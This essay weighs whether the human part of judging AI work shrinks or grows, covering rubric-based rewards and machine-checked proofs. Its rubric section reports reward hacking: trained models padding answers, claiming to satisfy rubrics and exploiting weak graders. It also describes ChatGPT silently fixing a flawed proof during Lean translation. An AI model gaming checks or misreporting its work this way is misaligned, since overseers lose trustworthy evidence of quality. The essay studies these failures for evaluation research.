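# Whether the human part of judging AI work shrinks or grows as AI becomes more capable

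## What the human part of judging AI work is, and how to measure it

When an AI system produces a program, a report or a scientific result, a person or a machine has to judge whether it is good enough to use. Ordinary programs can do part of the judging, other AI models can do another part, and people do the rest. People disagree about whether the human part will shrink or grow as AI improves. Some expect it to shrink because machines will learn to check more, while others expect it to grow because machines will produce more work, and harder work. They disagree partly about facts and partly because they measure different things under the same name.

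A firm might have an AI system write software that reports staff absences. To check the figures, a test program feeds in a month of made-up attendance records with known totals and compares the results. A check that a program can settle in this way, without opinion, is an *automatic check*. A second AI model scores the layout against the firm's style guide for internal reports. A model that scores work in place of a person is an *AI grader*. Then the manager who ordered the report decides whether it has the information she needs. If she wanted to see which teams will be short of people in January, a correct and tidy table of last year's sick days by surname would not show her that.

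Her decision is an example of the *human residue*, the part of judging whether work is good that a person must still do.

### Why the judging may need a person

Judging AI work may require a person because her wishes define success, because people judge that kind of work better than machines do, or because someone independent must answer for the decision.

What the absence report should show depends on what she means to do with it, so nobody can look it up. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2018), in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, reserve the word "judgment" for cases like this, in which nobody can code the aim of a decision in advance. The person has to think about what each outcome would be worth, which takes time.

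In other cases, the manager adds something only because she is currently more skilled than an AI grader. For example, she may know that eleven absences on one Friday were really a training day that somebody logged wrongly, while the grader accepts the figure as plausible.

Someone needs to be accountable once the firm acts on the report. If it disciplines an employee over absences that never happened, the employee will ask who accepted the software. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, argue that whoever directs a piece of work and accepts its results is accountable for all of it, however much of it AI did. They want independent auditors to question those people, without AI help, and development to stop if nobody can explain the work. The requirement in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is weaker. Developers must design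 high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and cannot do.

One reason to have a person judge AI work is that the person is better at it, and more capable AI can remove that reason entirely. Once an AI grader catches wrongly logged training days more often than the manager does, her skill is no longer a reason to ask her.

AI can only infer the reason from what she wants. A model that learns from two hundred of her past decisions may predict the next one well, leaving her to decide only the unusual cases. Agrawal and his co-authors raised the possibility that AI could learn to predict human judgment. But the predictions still depend on her past decisions, which go out of date. If she starts using the report to plan hiring, for example, somebody has to ask her again.

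More accurate AI does little to reduce the need for a person to be accountable for its work, because that need rests on law, contract and custom. But in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an essay on what happens when machine evaluation becomes very cheap, Hill (2026) points out that an organisation can use a policy to authorise a whole class of actions in advance, so that nobody has to sign off each one. A manager would then answer for one policy instead of several hundred approvals.

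Hill's own division roughly matches these reasons. Machine evaluation means scoring something against a criterion, organisational judgement means working out which grounds matter, and authorisation means deciding whether those grounds are enough to commit the organisation. The cost of one can fall without the others falling. An AI grader can confirm at almost no cost that the absence report follows the style guide, but the firm still won't know whether the style guide has the right requirements.

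Better machines can also change which judgments are worth having. In Agrawal and his co-authors' model, a decision-maker chooses between a safe option that pays S and a risky one that pays R in good conditions and r in bad ones, with R > S > r. Good and bad conditions are equally likely, and the average of R and r is below S, so without further information she chooses the safe option. A prediction machine reveals the conditions with probability e. Judgment means spotting a hidden benefit that raises R, or a hidden cost that lowers it, where either is large enough to change the choice.

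Without a prediction, she would choose the safe option anyway, so her judgment can change the decision only by spotting a hidden benefit. If the machine reports good conditions, she would take the risk, so her judgment can change the decision only by spotting a hidden cost. The value of spotting benefits is therefore proportional to 1 − e and the value of spotting costs is proportional to e, which means that better prediction makes spotting benefits less valuable and spotting costs more valuable. For the manager, the safe option is to keep the old paper report. While she cannot tell whether the new software works, her judgment is useful for spotting a special advantage that would justify the gamble. Once tests have shown that it works, her judgment is useful for spotting a drawback that nobody wrote down, such as a layout that makes people on parental leave look absent without permission.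 The model is very simple and describes what judgment is worth, not how many hours it takes, but it shows that "AI replaces judgment" and "AI makes judgment more valuable" can both be true in the same office.

### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

How much of the judging a machine can take over depends heavily on the kind of task. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, uses the AI researcher Jan Leike's 2024 distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks, which are two ends of a spectrum. A *crisp task*, such as proving a theorem, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A *fuzzy task*, such as working out what a research paper implies, lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result.

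A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Hardly anyone can state exactly what makes a picture a picture of a bus, but people recognise buses easily, so they can supervise a machine that does the same. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically wrong. In the absence report, the monthly totals are crisp. Whether the page is easy to read is fuzzy, but the manager can tell at a glance. Whether the report will lead team leaders to treat sick employees fairly over the next two years is also fuzzy, and the manager could be confidently mistaken about it.

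Scores of research proposals show roughly how much experts disagree on a fuzzy task. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic described a comparison of 92 pairs of proposals that its researchers had scored. For each proposal, the team drew one researcher's score at random and counted the higher-scoring proposal in each pair as the preferred one. It estimated human agreement at 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Counting only the pairs in which another researcher had scored both proposals gave 83%. An AI grader that matched one expert's preference 80% of the time would therefore agree with that expert about as often as a colleague would, and when they disagreed, it would be unclear which of them was right.

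Crisp tasks often contain fuzzy ones. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of automated red teaming, in which an AI system tries to provoke another into misbehaving. Somebody or something has to choose which behaviours to look for, how to build the test situation and how to read the transcript, even though the work looks like plain engineering. The absence totals also depend on judgements, such as whether a half-day at the dentist or a strike counts. The test program contains an answer to these questions, which a person either gave or accepted.

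Researchers disagree about how much the hidden calls matter. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) responds to a reader's objection that such calls run all through a piece of research and are too numerous to double-check. He agrees that there are many but says most arguably matter little. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned, because small choices feed into larger judgments about whether an experiment is valid. In the absence report, the calls about fonts seem to matter little, as Leike suggests, but those about strikes seem to matter a lot. It is hard to tell in advance which calls matter, and doing so is part of writing tests and *rubrics*, which are lists of separate criteria for scoring a piece of work.

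Whether a task needs a human judge doesn't depend only on how fuzzy the task is. An AI grader can take over a fuzzy task if it agrees with people on that task, and a clear-cut decision may still need a person to sign off and take responsibility for it.

### Share or total

Measuring whether the human residue is shrinking requires choosing between a share and a total. The *residue share* is the human residue as a fraction of all the judging the work needs. The *residue total* is the human residue in hours or number of judgments.

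The following figures are invented. In the first year, the absence software requires 100 acceptance decisions, each a yes or no on a feature or change. Automatic checks and AI graders make 92 of them, and the manager makes the other 8. A year later, the firm orders far more work from its AI systems, and the number of decisions rises to 1,000.

| Invented example | First year | A year later |
| --- | --- | --- |
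| Acceptance decisions in all | 100 | 1,000 |
| Decisions the manager makes | 8 | 30 |
| Minutes for each of hers | 5 | 5 |
| Her share of the decisions | 8% | 3% |
| Her total time | 40 minutes | 150 minutes |

Her share of the work fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the amount of work grew tenfold, so she now spends about 3.75 times as long on it. Her time would have stayed at 40 minutes only if her share had fallen to 0.8%. If the 30 decisions left to her were also harder than the old ones and took ten minutes each, she would spend five hours on them.

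Hill says this pattern could arise if cheap checking leads organisations to check much more. A firm that used to sample a tenth of its transactions could afford to evaluate all of them, and even a low rate of puzzling cases might then produce a longer queue for people. He presents this as a deduction and says better automation could equally shorten the queue. The outcome depends on how much is checked, how often exceptions occur and how much each one costs to resolve.

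The share can also mislead, because easily added machine checks increase the total. Suppose machines score the report on three criteria and the manager adds one judgment, so her share is a quarter. If the firm raises the number of machine criteria to twenty, her share drops below 5% even though her work hasn't changed. The definition therefore counts only the judging that the work needs, although in practice few organisations will know which of their criteria they could drop.

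The size of the human part also depends on whether it is measured as a share of all the work or only of the work humans do. Leike writes that decisions based on research taste, the sense of which questions are worth pursuing, take up only a very small fraction of the time his field spends on research. He finds this reassuring because automating everything else would let researchers get far more done even if taste stayed human. But if machines took over everything else, those decisions would make up nearly all of the human work, even though they would be a tiny share of the total.

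The total is more useful for staffing, because the manager has a fixed number of hours. The share is a better guide to how much the firm can expand its AI work per hour of her time.

### The same tasks or the newest ones

The invented 1,000 decisions mix old work with new. Suppose that 100 of them concern the same absence software as before. The AI grader has learned most of her preferences, and she now makes only 2 of those decisions. Another 100 concern a program that plans shifts across all the firm's sites, which AI systems could not have built a year earlier, and she makes 20 of those. The remaining 800 are routine, and she makes 8 of them, for a total of 30.

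Two correct ways of counting give opposite results. For the same task over time, her share fell from 8% to 2% and her time from 40 minutes to 10. But if we compare the most advanced work that AI could do each year, which was the absence software in the first year and the shift planner in the second, her share rose from 8% to 20% and her time from 40 minutes to 100.

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) observe that the first widely adopted uses of commercial AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, which people can check in seconds. Longer and more important tasks can't be checked as quickly. In their economic model, the cost of automating a task keeps falling with computing power, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience, so the gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check keeps widening. This result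 follows largely from the assumption that verification will continue to depend on people. They also consider AI systems that check other AI systems, and warn that shared blind spots would produce false confidence. How far that warning holds is an important empirical question.

A fixed task gives a clearer test of whether machines are getting better at judging. However, it predicts people's workload poorly, because firms do not keep ordering the same absence report. The newest tasks are closer to what people will face, but the human part of judging may grow on those tasks only because the firm has become more ambitious.

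### Judgment needed or judgment given

The figures so far are based on the assumption that the manager's 30 decisions were the ones that needed her. *Judgment needed* is the human judging required to keep bad work from being accepted. *Judgment given* is the judging people actually do. Only judgment needed belongs to the human residue, but most records show judgment given, because it leaves traces in calendars and approval logs.

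People can give more or less judgment than the work needs. If the manager adds up columns that the tests have already checked, she gives judgment that nobody needs. If she approves the last ten items on a Friday without opening them, she gives no judgment even though it is still needed. Bodkin and his co-authors call approval without comprehension meaningless, so a log of her clicks would overstate even the judgment she gave. They also expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm reviewers long before any of it becomes too difficult for experts to follow.

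People can give less judgment than is needed without being careless. In another part of their model, Agrawal and his co-authors have one person watch many decisions, some with more at stake than others, and assume that the more she watches, the worse she becomes at spotting hidden costs in any of them. Her best plan is to watch only the decisions above some level of stakes and leave the rest to the machine, even though her attention would have improved the decisions just below that level. A firm full of sensible managers would therefore give less judgment than is needed, so a fall in human checking is weak evidence that the need has fallen.

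*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction for companies that use AI to develop AI. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight a process needs and the oversight it gets. Its proposals also apply to other kinds of work. To measure judgment given, software could record how much of their time people spend reviewing AI output, though review time is a poor measure of how hard they are thinking.

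Judgment needed is harder to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the person. Chan and his co-authors suggest randomly sampling AI output, recording what kind of human review each item had, and tracking which items have defects, how serious the defects are and when they are found. If unreviewed items turn out no worse than reviewed ones, the review may have been unnecessary. The comparison is fair only between items of similar risk, because firms tend to send their most worrying work to a person. It also misses any defect that is never found.

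The manager could do a small version of this herself by carefully reviewing a random 50 of the 970 decisions that machines settled. Suppose she would have refused 5 of them. That suggests about 97 bad acceptances among the 970, though with so small a sample the true number could be quite different. Adding the 30 decisions she made herself brings the judgment needed to about 127 in 1,000, or nearly 13%. If the first year needed only the original 8%, her share has risen from 8% to 13% when measured by judgment needed, even though it has fallen from 8% to 3% when measured by judgment given.

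### Why AI safety researchers care

Alignment researchers, who try to get AI systems to do what people intend, hope to hand much of their work to AI. In the podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (AXRP, 2023), Leike described the aim as offloading as many of the field's tasks as possible to an automated system. The plan depends on being able to tell good alignment research from bad. Bowkis and colleagues argue that much of this research is fuzzy in a dangerous way, because people could approve work that looks convincing and wrongly conclude that a system is safe.

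If the human part of judging AI work is small, that would also help a quite different approach, which is to build advanced AI without models of people, meaning learned representations of what people want or approve of. Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) discuss this approach in *Thoughts on Human Models*, using the example of a system that designs a city's transit network. If the system has learned what people approve of, its design may have been shaped to look good to its human examiners. Their approval is better evidence if the system knows only about transit, because their judgment is then independent of the design. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a school test, which reveals less about a pupil who has practised on past papers than about one who has studied the subject.

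The difficulty they see is that somebody would first have to turn useful tasks into well-specified ones that make no reference to people, which is easier if most useful work can be judged with little human opinion. The absence totals are already close to that form, but the manager's question about January is not. Kumar and Garrabrant doubt that tasks can ever be completely separated from people, because a transit network is for passengers and even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it.

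## Splitting a task into parts that can be checked automatically

One reason to expect the human part of judging AI work to shrink is that people can often break a matter of opinion into small questions with definite answers, many of which a machine can settle. The idea behind this is that some tasks are much easier to check than to do, as the AI researcher Jason Wei explains in his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025). A Sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve and a moment to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, and some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can invent a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it benefits people would take years.

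Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He expects AI to solve every solvable task that is easy to check. He considers a task easy to check if everyone agrees what a good solution is, checking a solution takes seconds, a checker can handle many at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and solutions can be ranked as well as passed or failed. Training goes fastest under these conditions because it needs many quick, trustworthy scores.

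Calling this a "law" overstates the evidence. Wei's main evidence is that AI has solved most benchmarks, and nearly all the popular ones meet the first four conditions. But he also says that a benchmark that didn't meet them would struggle to become popular, so this record provides little evidence about tasks that are hard to check.

His most useful point for human judging is that preparation can make a task easier to check. Anyone can mark a maths competition with an answer key, and a programmer with thorough test cases can check a solution without reading the code. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. If the task is to name a Dutch footballer, a list of famous ones settles many answers, but somebody still has to look up the rest. In all these cases, somebody does part of the judging once, in advance, so later answers take less work to check.

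### Whether checking is easier than producing

In the LessWrong post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth gives a counterexample to the idea that checking is always easier than producing. Some computer programs eventually stop and others run forever. It is easy to write one that stops, such as a program that prints "hello", but no method can tell, for every possible program, whether it stops.

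Several people replied that whoever orders the work can set the terms. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the buyer can reject it or ask for a proof that it does. This seems a good answer to the example, because the buyer needs only one program that she can check.

Splitting a task into checkable parts is a weaker answer when the producer may be hiding something. In the discussion below the post, one side argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because nobody expects reviewers to catch every problem. The other side answered that AI systems could point out specific faults, which people could then easily confirm. A third commenter objected that confirming faults, however many, never shows that none are left.

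How much this matters depends on how much harm a missed fault would do. The manager in the earlier example can tolerate an absence report that is occasionally wrong. The discussion of a later post, *My AI model delta compared to Christiano*, concerns faults that could threaten human survival. If survival depends on even one property of an AI system that people can't check, easy checks on everything else don't make it safe to hand over the work of aligning that system.

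The available measurements give some support to the view that checking work is easier than producing it. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three AI models checked their own solutions to very hard maths problems step by step, and researchers compared the verdicts with those of human annotators. Each model judged a larger fraction of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A model that approved every step would have scored the same on both, so the checking was better than blanket approval. But according to *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), training a model to produce better answers does not bring matching gains in its ability to check them. If that holds generally, machine checking won't keep up with machine production unless developers train for it separately.

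In creative work, checking may be easier still. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) argues informally that a writer has to search for something both good and new, while a critic only has to react to it. However, the critic's verdict is approximate, so choosing the highest-scoring draft raises quality on average but doesn't guarantee it.

### Turning a list of criteria into a score

A rubric can stand in for an answer key when none exists. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a small model on medical and science questions through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model tries many answers, each answer gets a score called the reward, and training makes the kinds of answers that score high more likely.

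First, a stronger AI model read each question together with a reference answer and wrote a list of criteria, about seven or eight on average. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with severe acidosis should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe first dose is about 150. One criterion is that the answer gives the right formula, another that it recommends about 150, and a third that it explains why the first dose is only partial. The model labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall.

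An AI grader then read each answer and gave every criterion a 1 if the answer met it and a 0 if it didn't. The reward is the weighted share of the criteria met:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, each c is 0 or 1, and each w is a weight. The researchers used weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important criteria, 0.3 for optional criteria and 0.9 for pitfalls. They worded the pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earned the credit. An ordinary automatic check is the special case with a single criterion. The researchers also tried having the grader read the whole list and give one mark out of ten, which worked best overall.

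They compared this with training on marks out of ten from a grader that had no list. The best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with grading criteria written by doctors, and 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. Both are relative gains, not percentage points. The advantage was small over training with a grader that had no list but could see the reference answer. Training with a fixed list of generic criteria, such as "the response is concise", did worse because the list missed what each question needed. The GPQA-Diamond gain is smaller but in one way more convincing, because that test doesn't score answers with the kind of list the model trained on, as HealthBench does.

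Splitting a task also makes partial progress visible. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a post from August 2026, tested 12 models on reproducing an experiment from a well-known AI safety paper and marked their attempts against 14 requirements. Almost every attempt failed on a pass-or-fail basis until GPT-5, but the models had been meeting more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so poor that a checker would have had almost nothing to grade, so the task would have looked uncheckable in 2023. Some work that now seems purely a matter of opinion may seem so because current attempts are also too poor to grade. But this was a single task, and a published experiment is much easier to turn into a list of requirements than a good research idea is.

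### Using a program where a program will do

Gunjal and colleagues had an AI model mark every criterion, including those that a program could have settled. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated out those criteria when they trained a model on questions about images. If a criterion concerns a definite value, such as a time, an AI model extracts that value from the answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The extracting model never sees the correct value, so it can't copy it by mistake. An AI grader marks the remaining criteria, giving no credit, half credit or full credit. The researchers didn't allow an AI model to turn a vague criterion into a "yes" for a program to confirm.

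The method doesn't let minor criteria make up for major ones. An answer that fails one essential criterion, or only partly meets two, earns no reward. With three sets of training data, this method beat training with automatic checks alone by 0.8 to 1.7 points on average across 15 benchmarks. The gain is modest, perhaps because many of the questions already had answers that a program could check.

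How much a program can check depends on the field. *LifeSearch* (2026) is a benchmark for AI systems that write research reports on everyday and professional questions. Experts wrote 4,014 criteria for it, about 20 per task, and roughly 40% of them refer to a particular figure, event or document. These are the most obvious ones to check with a program, although an AI model might still have to find the figure in the text.

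### Six criteria for the absence report

The manager could write a list like this for her monthly absence report, using the weights from Gunjal and colleagues.

| Criterion | Weight | What can settle it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The totals match the attendance records | 1.0 | Program |
| Parental leave counts as authorised absence | 1.0 | Program |
| The report shows booked leave for each team in each week of January | 1.0 | Program |
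| Every team appears exactly once | 0.7 | Program |
| A note explains clearly how the report counts half-days and strikes | 0.7 | AI grader |
| The layout follows the style guide | 0.3 | AI grader |

A program can check four of the six criteria and an AI grader can check the other two, so once the list is written, she doesn't have to check any of them herself. But a report could meet all six and still print each employee's medical diagnosis beside their name. She could add a seventh criterion to rule that out, if she thought of it. It is harder to write a criterion for whether the report will lead team leaders to treat sick employees fairly, because nobody can tell that from the report alone.

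The formula also has a weakness. A report that leaves out January, which she most wanted to know about, still earns 3.7 of the total weight of 4.7, for a score of 0.79. The rule that Yu and colleagues used would give it a zero.

### When the score rises and the work gets worse

A model in training will exploit this weakness. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained a small model on medical questions with the usual weighted sum, then scored it on two sets of criteria. The first was HealthBench's detailed criteria for each case, which resemble the lists used in training. The second was a set of doctors' criteria that played no part in training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral. The first score rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while the second fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both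 of the doctors' criteria for that case.

To find out why, the researchers edited the untrained model's answers and measured how the reward changed. Naming one more relevant item, with no analysis, raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9. So a model can get a higher reward by leaving out that advice and mentioning an extra item.

Making the answers 42% shorter hardly helped, so length was not the main cause. Changing how the criteria combined helped more. When the researchers left every criterion unchanged but gave credit only for whole groups, the second score rose to 34.9, recovering about a third of the loss. This suggests that the criteria depend on one another. For example, a correct warning helps little if the reader can't find it among twenty other remarks. Still, none of the rubric rewards restored the score to 54.1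 while the model kept learning.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar reversal but attributed it to what the rubrics leave out. They asked three leading AI models to compare a medical model's answers before and after rubric training. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much wordier. In the rubrics the researchers analysed, 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Only 8.6% went to criteria about whether claims were true or whether the answer avoided something. It is much harder to list all the ways an answer can mislead than to list what a good answer contains.

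Both explanations are probably partly right. Grouping the existing criteria recovered a third of the loss without adding new ones, so omissions can't explain all of it. But they could explain much of the rest.

A model can also exploit the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria for which the medical model newly earned credit during training. With a weak grader, the share of these criteria that all three stronger judges rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a strong grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which answers claim to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. A keyword search flagged such claims in about three quarters of 4,096 answers from one trained model. For 41.2% of the questions, all eight answers received full marks, so the rubric scores no longer distinguished between them.

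Somebody has to score the same work in a second way to notice any of this, for example by giving an overall verdict without the list or by using criteria kept out of training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) has a stronger grader from a different model family re-mark the answers every 20 training steps. If the training score keeps rising while the second score stalls or falls, the model is probably learning to satisfy the list or the grader instead of learning the task.

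In most of these studies the second opinion also came from an AI model, even where doctors had written the criteria, so the evidence that human experts dislike the results is weaker than it first appears. One small study, *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026), did use human readers. Three Korean language and literature majors scored 6 student essays and 24 AI essays against 16 criteria. The AI essays averaged 18.35 points more out of 100. Much of that lead, 8.19 points, came from spelling and suitable register, which are easy to mark, but the total score doesn't show this. The student essays came first or tied for first on creativity and natural phrasing, where the readers agreed least.

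Rubric training doesn't always do this kind of damage. In the *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* experiments, the equivalent second score for writing tasks rose by 16 points, and the researchers can't yet explain why.

### Who writes the criteria

If machines apply the criteria, the human judgment may have moved into writing them, but models now write many of the criteria too. In one comparison, Gunjal and colleagues trained models with different lists of criteria and tested them on 1,000 HealthBench questions. The model trained with doctors' criteria scored 34.8%. Training with criteria that an AI model wrote using a reference answer gave 35.9%, and training with criteria written without one gave 32.0%. So the AI model could replace the doctors in writing the criteria if it had a good answer to work from, though some of the expert judgment had probably moved into that answer.

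Direct comparisons of AI-written and human-written criteria are less encouraging. In *RubricBench* (2026), the best automatic method recovered only 53.8% of the human-written criteria, and it started from general criteria chosen by people. One test case contained an impossible instruction to write code that would "handle all cases". The human-written criteria favoured an honest refusal, while the AI-written criteria penalised the refusal for containing no code and rewarded a made-up solution.

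*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) offers the explanation that applying a specification (a statement of what is wanted) is a kind of judging, while writing one is a kind of producing. If models are better at judging than at producing, they will be better at using a list of acceptable answers than at writing one. Their lists fail mostly by omitting acceptable answers. A human reviewer tends to miss these gaps too, because a missing item gives her nothing to object to.

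People can also contribute their judgement through a general guide, rather than writing a list of criteria for every task. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has an AI model compare two answers, note how they differ and write criteria for that pair alone. Human experts write the first version of the guide, which tells the model what kinds of criteria to write and which failures to treat as unacceptable. A search procedure then tries changes to the guide and keeps the versions whose results best match people's labels on about 2,000 comparisons. Specialists can revise the guide for their own field after studying its mistakes.

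Rubrics can take a lot of time to produce. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that 20 clinicians spent 919 hours over five months to produce 3,108 accepted rubrics. Each rubric took 17.7 minutes on average and cost about $29.50, compared with two cents for one written by an AI model. For *LexRubric* (2026), three legal experts worked in turn on each of 872 tasks, and the reference answers and rubrics cost about $154,000, or $177 per task.

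AI drafts of rubrics save time, but people still revise them. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint tasks, models drafted the rubrics and people spent about 150 hours developing them. For *Xpertbench* (2026), experts developed the AI drafts into detailed criteria and assigned the weights, at least one other expert reviewed each rubric, and senior experts spot-checked about 30% of the tasks. These figures show how much judgment people contributed, but a firm might need less, because the makers of a public benchmark have good reason to be thorough.

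Whether this work saves human time depends on how often somebody uses the list. Machines can apply an existing list cheaply. In the experiments for *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026), an AI model wrote a rubric for each programming task, and a typical task had 15 solutions to judge. Judging all 15 cost about 8 cents, a third of the cost of writing the rubric. Human time can be compared in a similar way. Suppose the manager takes 20 minutes to write her six criteria and would otherwise spend five minutes judging each report. She recovers the 20 minutes by the fourth report, and after a year of monthly reports she has saved 40 minutes, less any time spent adding criteria she forgot. If she orders only one report, reading it herself is quicker than writing the list.

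## What is left for people when proofs are checked by machine

The manager who wrote six criteria for her absence report could still have missed a seventh. Mathematicians, by contrast, can state a claim so exactly that a program can confirm a proof of it, however long the proof is. AI has also advanced very quickly in mathematics, as Wei's verifier's law would predict. Mathematics is therefore a good field for seeing which judgments people still make once a machine can check whether an argument is valid.

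### What a proof checker does

About a hundred years ago, David Hilbert defined proof in a way that leaves no room for opinion. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates his definition. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier statements, A and "A implies this statement". The last statement is the theorem. Checking such a list takes patience but no insight, so a computer can do it.

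Lean, the checker that AI companies mostly use, is a programming language for writing mathematics that a machine can check. Overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains for outsiders that a user writes a theorem and then its proof, and can put the word "sorry" where a proof is still missing. A small program called the kernel then rejects any step that doesn't follow from the stated definitions and axioms, so nobody has to trust the person or AI system that wrote the proof.

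Checking proofs by machine works well, though not perfectly. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers by an AI model, which claimed full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. A little under half of the papers came with Lean code. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard discusses them on his Xena blog in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). By mid-November three papers had been retracted because of a sign error, all of them without Lean code. Buzzard also mentions a bug in Lean itself of the kind that can let a false proof through, and warns that there may be others.

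### Whether the formal statement is the right one

The kernel checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement is what anybody meant. Buzzard gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample, but Lean still accepts the statement as well-formed. People would notice the mistake fairly soon, because the statement is false and nobody could prove it.

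A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. Suppose the firm wants a proof that its absence software never reports more people absent from a team than the team employs. Somebody writes this as "staff minus absentees is never negative", using natural numbers. In Lean, subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 10 − 12 = 0. The statement is therefore true of any two numbers, and Lean accepts a very short proof of it even if the software reports twelve absences in a team of ten. Lean also sets division by zero equal to zero, so a team with no recorded staff has an absence rate of 0%. These conventions are deliberate and experienced users know them, but the manager would have no reason to suspect them.

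Definitions can mislead in the same way. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that a user can redefine the plus sign to mean multiplication and then prove that 1 + 0 = 0. The kernel correctly accepts this proof, since 1 × 0 is 0, but the standard checking tools of the time gave no warning.

A person still has to read the statement and the definitions behind it. How long this takes has little to do with the length of the proof. Anthropic's Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is 13 million lines long, but the theorem itself takes a couple of lines and uses definitions from Mathlib, a library that human experts have checked. The statement of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite symmetries, is much harder to read. In the startup Axiom Math's AI-generated Lean proof, the file with the statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of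 code, and a reader would have to go through the 5,600 or so that contain the definitions that matter. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked that library's definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases.

He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. This is reasonable evidence against some errors. If one definition in the list described the wrong group, the list would probably miss a real group, and the theorem would be false and unprovable. But a successful proof doesn't rule out that the statement is too weak.

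People may have less to read as they check definitions once and reuse them. For now, though, AI is moving into areas where trusted definitions don't exist. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, one of the best-known open problems, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib just to state it.

### How often the text and the code disagree

Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to settle an algebra question open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. The 13% is roughly the share of cases in which "comes with Lean code" would mislead a reader who didn't check. It isn't an error rate for translation into Lean, because OpenAI never claimed that the code covered everything. The figure also leaves out code that states almost the right theorem, and for many of the papers nobody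 had yet carefully compared the code with the theorem.

Cole (2026), in *Millennium Prize Problems Status Update*, reports that Martin Vechev's group at ETH Zurich found mismatches in work from OpenAI and Axiom and among 29 other AI-assisted proofs. The group then built HumanLean, a system that produces Lean code people can more easily compare with the text. Human reviewers found no mismatches in nine papers that it translated. This is encouraging, but the sample is small. If one paper in four had a mismatch, a sample of nine would still contain none about 8% of the time.

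A formal proof can match the written theorem but not the written argument. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1, and asked it to translate the argument into Lean. The proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). ChatGPT corrected the factors without mentioning it and returned a valid Lean proof, so the wrong written proof appeared to have been formally verified.

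Bastounis and colleagues found the same thing on a larger scale in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. An estimate in the written proof requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five, which makes the Lean result weaker. The Lean proof also uses a different sum. They accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they object to treating the code as evidence for the written proof.

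Leonardo de Moura, a cofounder of the organisation that develops Lean, told Cole that mistakes in stating problems are serious but differences in the argument worry him less. That seems right for someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to use the four-derivative estimate in her own work has to check it herself.

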